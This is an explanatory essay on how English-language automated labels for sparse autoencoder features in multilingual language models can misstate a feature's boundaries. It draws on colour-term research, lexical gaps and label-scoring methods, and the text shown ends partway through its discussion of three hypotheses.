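# Features shared across languages in multilingual models, and the effect of labelling them in English

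## Features, labels and words that differ between languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. Researchers have found units inside these models that respond to a meaning more or less regardless of the language that expresses it. There are far too many units for people to describe by hand, so other language models write the descriptions, nearly always in English. English words divide up the world differently from words in other languages, so some descriptions may get the limits of a unit's meaning wrong.

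A unit may be described in English as "blue", but Russian has no ordinary word with the same range. According to Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Russian speakers must distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), whereas English speakers can call both "blue". Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) count the two as separate basic colour categories. Under Berlin and Kay's 1969 criteria, restated in *Florence "blues" are clothed in triple basic terms*, a basic term is a single word, does not fall under any other basic colour, applies to more than a limited class of objects, and is salient to all speakers. So *goluboy* is not a shade of *siniy* in the way that navy is a shade of blue.

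The unit might respond to both Russian words, to *siniy* alone, or strongly to one and weakly to the other. Its label would be "blue" in every case. English can express the difference with an everyday phrase like "dark blue", but the writer of the label would have to notice that the difference matters.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that responds to some property of the text. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is active, or "fires". Researchers still disagree about exactly what counts as a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature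 Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition broad enough to include single neurons, but neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual way around that problem. An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for every feature, *f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where the function σ sets most strengths to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as *x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d. Training pushes *x̂* towards *x* while keeping few strengths non-zero. Each column of *W*_d becomes the direction of one feature. The dictionaries that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* range from about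 16,000 to 262,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

This training makes no reference to the words or dictionaries of any human language. If a feature for blue appears, it is because it helps to reconstruct the activations, and it can cover whatever range of colours the model learned to group together in its own training. That range may match the English word "blue", a Russian word, or neither.

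### From examples to a label

Labelling starts with finding where a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 text collection through the model and recorded every feature's activity. They then gave passages that activated each feature to an explainer, a language model that writes the feature's label. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, saw 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked. One feature fired on "return", "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "regression", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

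A feature's label depends a good deal on which passages are used to write it. The simplest method uses the passages on which the feature is most active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, picked the 20 strongest fragments and showed GPT-4 five of them. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from top examples tend to be concise and specific but fail to describe passages on which the feature is less active. Sampling from the whole range of activity captures more of those passages but sometimes produces a label too broad to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two methods, using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activity range. The weak examples are probably the important ones for studying a feature's limits, since they show where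 it is close to not firing at all.

A scorer, also a language model, then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature is active. In detection, the scorer is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer assesses whether they fit the label. Older work relied on simulation, in which the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token and researchers correlate these predictions with the real values.

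Suppose a detection test has 20 passages and the feature is active on 10 of them. Using only the label, the scorer picks 8 passages, and the feature is active on 6 of those. Precision is the share of picks that are correct, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of active passages that the scorer found, 6/10 or 0.6. A label that is too broad lowers precision, and one that is too narrow lowers recall. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) calls the corresponding qualities of a description purity and coverage.

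Both numbers depend on which passages are in the test. Random inactive passages are mostly about unrelated subjects, so even an imprecise label can score well on them. This is presumably why *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 harder passages per feature, on which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active.

A more basic reason to be wary of good scores is that a scorer can achieve them without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) analysed 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of inactive passages that the scorer correctly rejects. (In the example above, that is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7.) The language-model scorers reached 0.838, while a rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the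 middle token was marked reached 0.979. The rule worked because the pipeline had trimmed most active examples so that the strongest token sat in the middle. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code because the stored runs did not include them, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well.

Labels carry some information. When Chen cut passages at random places instead, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given each feature's own label and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. Still, a high score from a standard pipeline is weak evidence that a label is accurate, and even weaker evidence that it is accurate for borderline cases.

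These labels and tests mostly concern what activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a feature also affects what the model writes, and that this effect can differ from what activates the feature. One of their features activates mainly on sentences about financial and business competition, but amplifying it pushes the output towards war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The feature boundary separates inputs that activate a feature from those that do not, so it concerns the feature's inputs rather than its effect on the output.

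### Where English enters

English enters this process through the text that supplies the examples, the explainer's training, the language of the label, and the scorer.

The labelling methods in Feldhus and Kopf's overview repeatedly use general text collections such as OpenWebText, C4, the Pile and RedPajama-v2, in which English dominates. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, has a page for a feature of the model Gemma 2 2B labelled "explains". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label, and the page draws on 16,384 prompts from a version of the Pile. If such a sample contains no Russian, the explainer gets no evidence of how the feature responds to *goluboy*. The choice of dataset matters even within one language, since different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues note from earlier work.

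This part is not hard to change. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) ran the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues on examples from 15 languages and interpreted 540 features for about $50, most of it spent on scoring. However, those features were language-specific, active mainly on text in one language. The blue problem arises for shared features, which are active on the same meaning in two or more languages.

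An explainer's training may also affect its labels. Most explainers are general-purpose assistants, and English usually has the largest share of their training text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, names Gemini Flash Lite as Neuronpedia's default explainer and also uses labels by Claude Sonnet. Feldhus and Kopf recommend studying which kinds of concept explainers favour and which they miss. They do not mention the explainer's language in this recommendation, but it seems natural to include it.

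Feature labels are written in English and have been getting shorter. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, on Neuronpedia's blog, that long descriptions are slow to read and take up space on the screen, so a new method tells the explainer to leave out padding. The new method labels one feature "sounds", where the old one used 23 words. Another feature, previously described as a mixture of locations, political words and code, became "cities". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* page, which collects the output of a related method, includes the labels "cute", "office" and "future". These short labels are convenient, and in many cases probably more accurate than the ones they replaced. But a one-word label has no room for a qualification, so readers will tend to assume that the feature covers exactly what the English word covers. The wording also affects which features people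 find, because Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million features and other vectors by similarity to the text of their labels.

Finally, the scorer has to interpret an English label, usually against the same kind of passages the explainer saw. If those passages include no Russian, an error that appears only in Russian does not lower the label's score. Using a different model as scorer does not fix this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small each write labels and test the other's. This guards against a model agreeing with its own phrasing, but neither model can catch an error on text that the test leaves out.

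Feldhus and Kopf note in their limitations section that the vast majority of the research they survey uses English-language models and text. They call it a largely open question how far the methods and concepts carry over to other languages. According to Karne, earlier evaluations of labels also stayed within one language.

### Shared features and correct labels

An English label can misdescribe the boundaries of a feature even if the feature is shared across languages.

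*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes a neuron described in English as responding to the German word *kalter* or its variants, including the Spanish *fria*, in the context of cold conditions or weather. Both words mean "cold", so the neuron appears to be shared by German and Spanish. The description doesn't make clear whether the neuron also fires on English "cold", or on mentions of a cold drink in any of the three languages.

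Researchers can measure sharing without any labels. Karne runs a text *s* through the model and collects the set *F*(*s*) of features with activation above zero at the final token. The overlap between two texts is then the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either:

*J*(*s*, *s′*) = |*F*(*s*) ∩ *F*(*s′*)| / |*F*(*s*) ∪ *F*(*s′*)|

If an English sentence activates 15 features, its Russian translation activates 12, and they share 9, then 18 features are active on at least one of the two and the overlap is 9/18, or 0.5. This figure means little without a baseline from unrelated sentences, which also share some features.

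Researchers can also study sharing without identifying individual features. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave six models colour descriptions in several languages and compared the distances between colours inside each model. Agreement between languages ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 and was highest in the early-to-intermediate layers, so the models' arrangement of colours is partly shared across languages. This gives some support to the idea of a shared "blue" feature, but it does not show which shades such a feature would cover.

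Testing a label's boundary takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers use the label to predict where the feature will fire in other languages and then check those predictions. A feature that fires on "blue" and on *siniy* (dark blue) but never on *goluboy* (light blue) would count as shared, but the label "blue" would still be wrong about much of what Russian speakers say about blue things. Conversely, a language-specific feature can have an accurate English label.

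The worry about labels stems from linguistic relativity, an old idea in linguistics that the language people speak affects how they think. Its strong form claims that language determines thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* supplement describes this form as commonly dismissed as implausible. A weaker claim is that a vocabulary makes some distinctions easy or even compulsory to express and leaves others to optional phrases, without making any thought impossible.

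The case against English labels requires only the weaker claim, that a language influences which distinctions its users attend to. An explainer may well represent the difference between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) internally, and it can certainly write "dark blue" if the examples prompt it to. Perhaps the closest parallel is the psychologist Dan Slobin's hypothesis, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the distinctions a language requires direct people's attention while they are composing speech or writing in it, and that the effect fades afterwards. Explainers compose their labels in English, which does not require them to say which blue they mean.

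## How languages divide meaning differently

Russian's two words for blue matter for labels because such mismatches aren't rare. Linguists have found similar ones in words as ordinary as "uncle", "rice" and "hand", and large databases now give some idea of how common they are.

### Lexical gaps and colexification

A lexical gap occurs when one language has a word for a concept that another can express only with a phrase. Northern Sami has separate words for a father's elder brother (*eahki*), a father's younger brother (*čeahci*) and a mother's brother (*eanu*), all of whom English speakers call "uncle". Gaps also occur for general concepts. Korean has separate words for cooked and uncooked rice but no general word like the English "rice".

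*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) counts the gaps in kinship vocabulary, where a language has no word for a concept. It lists 198 kinship concepts and identifies 37,370 gaps across 699 languages. Many languages, for example, have no equivalent of "cousin" and instead have up to 16 more specific words, which separate male from female cousins, elder from younger, and so on. Speakers of ten languages checked the gaps inferred from Wiktionary and confirmed 99–100% of them. The method missed about 15% of the real gaps, so the total is probably an undercount.

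The number of gaps also depends on what counts as a word. Khishigsuren and colleagues accept fixed expressions, so they find no gap in English for "elder brother". Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, accept only single words, which means English does have a gap there. The stricter rule is easier to apply, because even native speakers disagree about which phrases are fixed. Under that rule, English also has a gap for Russian *siniy*, even though "dark blue" is a familiar phrase, so a gap in this sense doesn't mean that speakers struggle to express the idea.

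Colexification is the use of one word form for two concepts that another language names separately. Vietnamese *tay* means both hand and arm, and Russian *noga* means both foot and leg. Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, collected such cases from about 1.4 million word forms. In their data, languages group the concepts of tree, wood and forest differently. Russian has one word for a tree and for wood. Yaqui has one word for a tree and a forest and another for wood, while French *bois* can mean wood or a forest.

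The term covers several kinds of double meaning. *Tay* is broader than "hand", German *böse* has the related senses "angry" and "evil", and the English "ear" of a person and "ear" of corn are unrelated words that sound alike. Only the first two cases raise much doubt about where one concept ends and another begins.

These descriptions depend on a reference language, which is usually English. A linguist who started from Vietnamese could just as well report that English speakers split one concept, *tay*, in two. An earlier version of the database had a related problem with Vietnamese *xanh*, which means both blue and green. It listed "blue or green" as a single concept, so the colexification disappeared from the data.

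Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, looked for mismatches in Bible translations, where a given verse has roughly the same meaning in every language. They took an English concept, found the strings of letters in another language that best matched the verses containing it, and then checked which English words occurred alongside those strings. Starting from "hair", they found Yoruba *irun*, which matched both "hair" and "wool". Swahili *tumbo* matched both "belly" and "womb".

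For "bird", the match was one-to-one in only 687 of 1,331 languages. In another 579, the strings also appeared in verses about closely related things, such as doves or flying. Some of this mismatch may come from matching strings of letters within a single book. Liu and colleagues also found that concrete concepts were more likely than abstract ones to match one-to-one, so "bird" should be among the better cases.

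### Colour words

Colour is the classic test case, probably because researchers can show the same samples to speakers of any language. According to the linguist Dan Dediu, some languages have only two or three basic colour terms, roughly "light", "dark" and "red". Others have more than ten. Many languages have a single word for green and blue. Alldrick (2025), in *Colour terms and bilingualism*, found 6 basic colour terms in Tatar and 12 in Russian, even among people in Tatarstan who speak both languages.

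In the 1960s Brent Berlin and Paul Kay looked for order in this variety. They asked speakers of 20 languages to name 329 colour chips and added the colour vocabularies of 78 more languages to their data, according to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*. In their 1969 book they claimed that almost all of these languages draw their basic colour words from the same 11 categories: black, white, grey, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, orange, pink and purple. They also claimed that languages add colour terms in a predictable order.

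The World Color Survey later extended this kind of comparison to 110 unwritten languages and found that the best examples of colours were more alike across languages than the borders between them. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on more than 110 languages, in which the shades that people pick as best examples cluster near white, black, red, green, yellow and blue, while the borders are vaguer and vary with language and culture. In the paper's own experiment, 92 people named 18 samples of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. They gave the expected name to highly saturated samples 74% of the time and to weakly saturated ones 25% of the time.

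Berlin and Kay themselves thought Russian might have a twelfth category, a second blue. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) list other languages with two basic blues: Ukrainian, Belarusian, Italian, Turkish, Greek, Maltese, Japanese and Thai.

### The Russian blues experiment

To test whether differences in vocabulary affect anything besides speech, earlier researchers showed people a colour and then asked them to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the two colours were on either side of the English boundary between green and blue. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that speakers of Berinmo, whose colour categories differ from the English ones, did better when the colours were on either side of a Berinmo boundary. Critics objected that people might have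 remembered the colour's name as well as its appearance.

Winawer and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to avoid this. They showed people three blue squares, one above and two below, and asked which of the lower squares matched the upper one. The squares stayed on the screen until the person answered, so nobody had to remember the colours. The colours came from a scale of 20 blues running from *goluboy* (light blue) to *siniy* (dark blue). The two lower squares were sometimes on the same side of the boundary between the two Russian categories and sometimes on opposite sides.

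Participants also did the task while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, which occupies language, and while remembering a pattern of squares on a grid, which doesn't. After exclusions, the analysis covered 21 speakers of each language. These are the average response times in milliseconds when the two lower squares were only two steps apart on the scale:

| Second task | Russian speakers, across the border | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the border | English speakers, same side |
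|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at telling squares apart when the colours fell on opposite sides of the border between light and dark blue than when they fell on the same side. A second task using a grid pattern left most of this advantage in place, while one using digits removed it. When the squares were four steps apart on the colour scale, which made them easier to distinguish, there was no advantage even without a second task. English speakers placed the border at almost the same point on the scale but were not reliably faster across it.

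Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers cannot avoid distinguishing the two blues, which English speakers can also tell apart. They argued that language affects the judgement while a person is making it. If Russian had permanently changed its speakers' vision, rehearsing digits should have made no difference. However, on the harder pairs with no second task, Russian speakers were less accurate across the border (87%) than on the same side of it (93%), which fits this account less well. Further analyses suggested that they were not simply trading accuracy for speed.

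Martinovic and colleagues suspect that dark colours produced the effect. People find it harder to tell two dark blues apart against a light background, and the 2007 analysis averaged these slow dark pairs with the light ones to get the same-side figure. The Russian speakers were also slower overall, which tends to magnify such differences, and each pair of colours had only four trials.

A repeat of the task, with 40 trials per pair and 15 of the original 20 blues, found no advantage at the border among 17 Russian speakers and 18 controls in Aberdeen. A preregistered second experiment with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow found none either. The result depended somewhat on the analysis. When the analysis included very slow responses and assumed the same border for everyone, the Aberdeen participants were faster at the border, but this held for the whole sample as well as for the Russian speakers.

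This seriously challenges the original result, though dark colours don't explain all of it. Dark pairs should have stayed slow while people rehearsed digits, so the advantage should have persisted, but it vanished. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the digit task, which is the part of the experiment that most directly implicates language.

Russian speakers did differ in naming, switching from *siniy* to *goluboy* over a narrower range of shades than the controls did from "dark blue" to "light blue". But the border between *siniy* and *goluboy* was less firm than people might expect between two basic colours. In the Moscow experiment, it moved when participants saw more light or more dark samples, while the border between *goluboy* and green did not.

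In the largest test so far, 3,912 people completed grids of blue tiles in a "color guesser" game (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, 2025, *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*). Between them they spoke 80 native languages, 16 of which have separate words for lighter and darker blue. Here too, speakers of those 16 languages did not differ significantly from the others in speed or accuracy.

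Other results still favour an effect of language on colour perception. Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, asked people to find the odd one out among 12 coloured squares. They tested the border between *serandu* and *burou*, two colour words in the language of the Himba, in Namibia. English speakers divide the region around that border among words like "purple", "lilac" and "pink". Himba speakers were 47 milliseconds faster when the odd square was across the border from the others than when all the squares were on one side, compared with 16 milliseconds for British participants. The Himba were slower overall, which might inflate their figure, but their advantage was still about twice the British one as a share of response time.

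The evidence from bilinguals is mixed too. *Bilinguals perceive shades differently based on which language they are using* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which Lithuanian-Norwegian bilinguals told light and dark blue apart faster when using Lithuanian, which has two words for blue. *Lexical color categories in balanced proficient bilinguals* (Simoncelli and Kihlstedt, 2025) calls the evidence inconclusive.

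If colour words affect perception at all, the effect is a difference of a fraction of a second on difficult comparisons, and it appears in some tasks but not others. None of these experiments suggests that English speakers fail to see a difference that Russian speakers see.

This reassurance does not automatically extend to language models, because people learn about colour by looking as well as by talking, while a model trained only on text has only words. In simulations from *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, networks modelled on Russian represented shades of blue as further apart than networks modelled on English did (a dissimilarity of 11.93 against 7.92). For shades of green, which both languages cover with one word, the dissimilarities were almost equal.

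### Comparing whole vocabularies

Two languages can each have a word for the same thing but relate it differently to other things. Researchers study this by comparing each word's neighbours in a space of word vectors, which models derive from the contexts in which words occur. According to *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) found that words in highly structured domains, such as number and quantity, align better across languages than words for natural kinds and common actions. Wang, Qin and Liu report a similar pattern in a comparison of 196 basic concepts across 81 languages.

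Their measure avoids matching words between languages directly. For each language, they calculate how far apart every pair of concepts is, then ask whether another language puts the pairs in the same order. Suppose that in one language "hand" and "arm" are the closest pair, "hand" and "river" come next, and "arm" and "river" are furthest apart. If the second language has the same closest pair but the other two in reverse order, the rank correlation ρ (Spearman's) is 0.5. The dissimilarity is

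*d* = 1 − ρ

which is also 0.5 here. A value of 0 means the same order, 1 means no relation between the orders, and 2 means that one is the reverse of the other. With 196 concepts there are 19,110 pairs to rank.

In multilingual BERT, an encoder (a model that turns text into vectors), the average dissimilarity was .874 for sociocultural concepts and .924 for concepts of nature and motion. The broad sociocultural group includes numerals, colours, time, tools and many properties and actions. In a second encoder, XLM-R-large, both figures were higher (.922 and .977), but the difference between them was similar. The difference remained when Wang and colleagues regrouped some of the concepts. More distantly related languages differed more in every domain.

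All these figures are close to 1. Even for sociocultural concepts in multilingual BERT, the correlation between two languages averages only about .13. This is very weak, though better than chance, since every average was better than those from all 2,000 random reshufflings of the concepts. Taken at face value, it would mean that languages hardly agree on how basic concepts relate to each other.

That seems too pessimistic, and the method is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues gave the encoders isolated words, so a word with several meanings got one blended vector. The encoders date from 2019 and 2020 and handle some languages badly. More than half of the Javanese words got identical vectors, so the researchers had to drop the language. The researchers also read only the last layer, whereas Loyola and colleagues found the most agreement about colours in earlier layers. Such noise pushes the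 correlation towards zero even where languages agree. The ranking of domains is therefore more believable than the size of the differences, and Wang and colleagues say the pattern still needs checking against human judgements.

### Finding lexical gaps in a model

Newer models can help with the narrower task of picking out words that have no equivalent in another language. Jung and colleagues tried this on Korean and English adjectives for emotions. A bilingual model should place a Korean word close to a good English equivalent, but if there is none, even the nearest English word should be some distance away.

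They put each adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and took its vector from models trained only on Korean and English. Then they measured how similar each word's vector was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Some vectors are close to almost all the others, so the score corrects for how densely packed the nearby vectors are. Across 4,000 variations in the model, layer and processing, words with no equivalent had lower scores than other words in 94% of cases from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean.

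A simple classifier then combined the scores from several models and layers. Its AUC was 0.81 for Korean words and 0.76 for English ones. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen gap word above a randomly chosen ordinary word, so guessing would score 0.5. At the chosen threshold, the classifier found 18 of 19 Korean gap words and 26 of 27 English ones. It missed "lovesick" and a Korean word with two meanings, only one of which lacks an English equivalent.

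The threshold also flags words that have equivalents, so the method is better for listing candidates for bilingual speakers to check than for deciding whether a particular word has an equivalent. Jung and colleagues have tested it on only one pair of languages and one kind of word. Still, the models evidently don't represent every Korean emotion word in the same way as its closest English counterpart. Forcing the two languages' vectors into alignment generally made gap words harder to separate, which suggests the difference is already present in the models' own activations.

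### What languages have in common

Universalists can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the variation stays within narrow limits. The best examples of colours that languages share support this view, as does kinship. When Khishigsuren and colleagues generated every combination of sex, age and family relationship, many of the resulting concepts had no word in any language. Wang and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier research, that kinship and colour vocabularies balance being informative against being simple. Only some ways of dividing a family or a spectrum do this well, so unrelated languages often arrive at similar ones.

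Colexifications also recur across languages. Tjuka and colleagues note that Slavic languages and some languages in South-East Asia have one word for both hand and arm. Hands and arms are attached and move together, which may be why people in different places group them.

The strongest universalist evidence comes from separating how people name things from how they judge them. Barbara Malt and colleagues found in 1999 that people who name everyday artefacts differently can still agree on how similar those artefacts are. In 2008 Malt and another group found that words for locomotion in different languages reflect a common physical distinction between walking and running. Wang and colleagues cite both studies, the first as a reason not to assume that differences between word vectors match differences in how speakers think. The same caution applies to features. A feature that fires on both Russian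 and English text might respond to similarities that speakers of both languages recognize, even where neither language has a word that covers exactly those cases.

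## How English labels could miss a feature's boundary

If a feature groups cases that no English word groups, a one-word English label will be wrong about some of them. The argument that this happens in practice goes like this:

1. A feature's boundary need not match the range of any English word.
2. An explainer that has to write a short English label tends to choose an existing English word.
3. Standard scoring may not lower a label's score when the word covers more or less than the feature does.
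4. So some labels will have the boundary of an English word where the feature has a different one.

The conclusion applies only to some labels, and with millions of them it would be surprising if it were false. The more important questions are how often labels miss a feature's boundary and whether using English causes this. Short labels in Russian or Vietnamese might be wrong just as often, in different places.

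### Do features follow English words?

SAEs aren't trained to match features to words, and some features clearly have different boundaries from any one word. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", a much narrower range than that of "stop". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested a feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on locks in the programmer's sense, which keep two parts of a program from interfering with each other. It fired on Python, C++ and Java code but not on "He turned the lock on the door." The feature is narrower than the English word "lock", yet it covers several programming languages. The argument about English labels depends on something similar happening with human languages.

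Other features respond mainly to one English word, but their labels describe a broader concept. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found that the token it responds to most strongly is consistently "forever". Their method, which uses the feature's direction and no example text, produced the label "forever". Han and colleagues likewise found that a feature with a label about land-based habitats and animals was mostly responding to the word "terrestrial". An English label can describe features like these almost perfectly by quoting the word.

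Both papers present selected cases, so they don't show which kind of feature is more common. Their examples are also mostly in English or code. If the "forever" feature also fired on the Russian word *navsegda*, it would look more like a feature for a meaning, and its boundary would again be uncertain.

### Do explainers choose existing words?

In the standard prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to be concise, to summarize patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens, and not to list possible interpretations. The instruction about lists is probably meant to stop explainers from hedging. But the natural label for a feature that covers hands and arms is "hand or arm", which resembles a list.

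Even so, their explainer often produces labels longer than one word. One begins "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency" and includes four examples. The premise fits Neuronpedia's newer one-word labels better than these.

People also write short labels. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed the labels that experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels averaged about three words, and only 235 of them were different. The experts gave 101 features the same label, "plural nouns". Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information, and the label provides 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits leave a reader who knows the label with the equivalent of a choice among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

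Some of this repetition is harmless, since two models, or two layers of one model, may well each have a feature for plural nouns. But the experts evidently knew more than they put in the labels. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain a hedge such as "mostly" or "except". The notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages, none of which are in the label. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive but did not test this.

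### Would the score reveal the mistake?

Two invented examples show when it would.

Suppose a feature fires on light blue things but never on dark blue ones, and an explainer labels it "blue". A detection test has 50 active passages and 50 random inactive passages from a large text collection. Using the label, a careful scorer accepts all 50 active passages. The scorer would also wrongly accept a passage about something dark blue, but such passages are rare. If they make up one in 1,000 of the collection's inactive passages, a random set of 50 contains none about 95% of the time (0.999^50 ≈ 0.95), and the label scores 100%.

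Now replace the random passages with 50 about navy uniforms and other dark blue things. The feature is inactive on all of them, but the scorer accepts them all because they are blue. It is right about 50 passages out of 100, no better than a coin toss. If *h* of the 50 inactive passages are about dark blue things, then

accuracy = (50 + 50 − *h*) / 100 = 1 − *h*/100

The feature and the label are the same throughout. Only the choice of inactive passages moves the score from 100% to 50%.

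Standard tests are much closer to the version with random passages. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active and 100 inactive examples, and most of their features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. They acknowledge that random inactive passages therefore can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. The median detection accuracy was only about 0.75 for real labels, compared with 0.51 for random ones, so a mistake about dark blue could easily go unnoticed among other errors.

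The other invented feature fires equally on hands and arms, much as Vietnamese *tay* covers both, but the explainer labels it "hand". Of the 50 active passages, 25 are about hands and 25 are about arms. The scorer accepts the 25 about hands and rejects everything else. Precision is 1 (25/25), but recall is 0.5 (25/50) and accuracy is 75%.

So this mistake lowers the score even in an ordinary test. It can still go unnoticed if the feature is somewhat stronger on hands and the test uses only the feature's strongest examples. If 48 of those examples are about hands and 2 are about arms, recall is 0.96 and accuracy is 98%.

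When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only one feature's top examples, it described the concept of a buffer. When they sampled from the feature's whole range of activity, the label also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Catching labels that are too narrow requires more varied active examples, and harder inactive examples are needed to catch those that are too broad.

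### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a passage that fits a plausible but wrong label but doesn't activate the feature. The dark blue passages are hard negatives for the label "blue". In real tests, researchers don't know in advance which passages to use, so they have tried several ways of finding them.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble ones that do. The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 blog post, took non-activating sentences from neighbouring features, which have similar directions. McCann proposes scoring a label by how well it separates a feature from its neighbours. The scorer rates how well the label fits each of two passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The discrimination score is the share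 of pairs in which the feature's own passage gets the higher rating.

If a light blue feature and a dark blue feature are both labelled "blue", the label doesn't distinguish them, so the discrimination score is about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann has not yet tried it with a language model as scorer. It also works only if the dictionary contains a suitable neighbour. Without a dark blue feature, the method may never find the dark blue passages.

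Another option is to write new passages. In Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, a language model proposes several labels, writes text to test each one, and revises the labels based on the feature's activations. Neuronpedia's label for one feature of Qwen3-4B described negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case, in which text written from the label "web development instructions" didn't activate a feature that was specific to the programming language Dart.

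Han and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with SAGE's on three models, at four layers each. When a language model used the labels to write text that would activate the feature, Neuronpedia's scored 0.09 to 0.75 and SAGE's scored 0.23 to 0.97. The ranges were much closer for predicting activity in existing text, at 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia and 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE. The comparison covered only ten features per layer, and the writing test favours SAGE because it closely resembles SAGE's own procedure. Still, a test on existing text evidently misses a good deal.

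Testing a label by writing passages from it doesn't help much when the label is too narrow. A model given the label "hand" will write about hands, the feature will fire every time, and the label will pass. EleutherAI recognized this problem with the "stop" feature, where a model might write only about "don't stop" and never try "won't stop". To find the mistake in "hand", the tester has to think of arms. Another language could help even if all the labels stay in English, because a Vietnamese speaker would have an obvious reason to test both hands and arms.

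### Three hypotheses about wrong labels

An explainer could label the light blue feature "blue" for at least three reasons, and the right remedy depends on which one applies.

One hypothesis is that an English label misses a feature's boundary because English cannot express it. This is false for colours, because the English phrase "light blue" is enough. It is a little more plausible for emotion words that take a paragraph to explain, though a paragraph of English would probably be enough for those too. If the hypothesis were true for colours, even a long and careful English label would separate light blue from dark blue no better than "blue" does. A Russian label would do better, but translating it into English would remove the advantage, so the remedy would be to write labels in another language.

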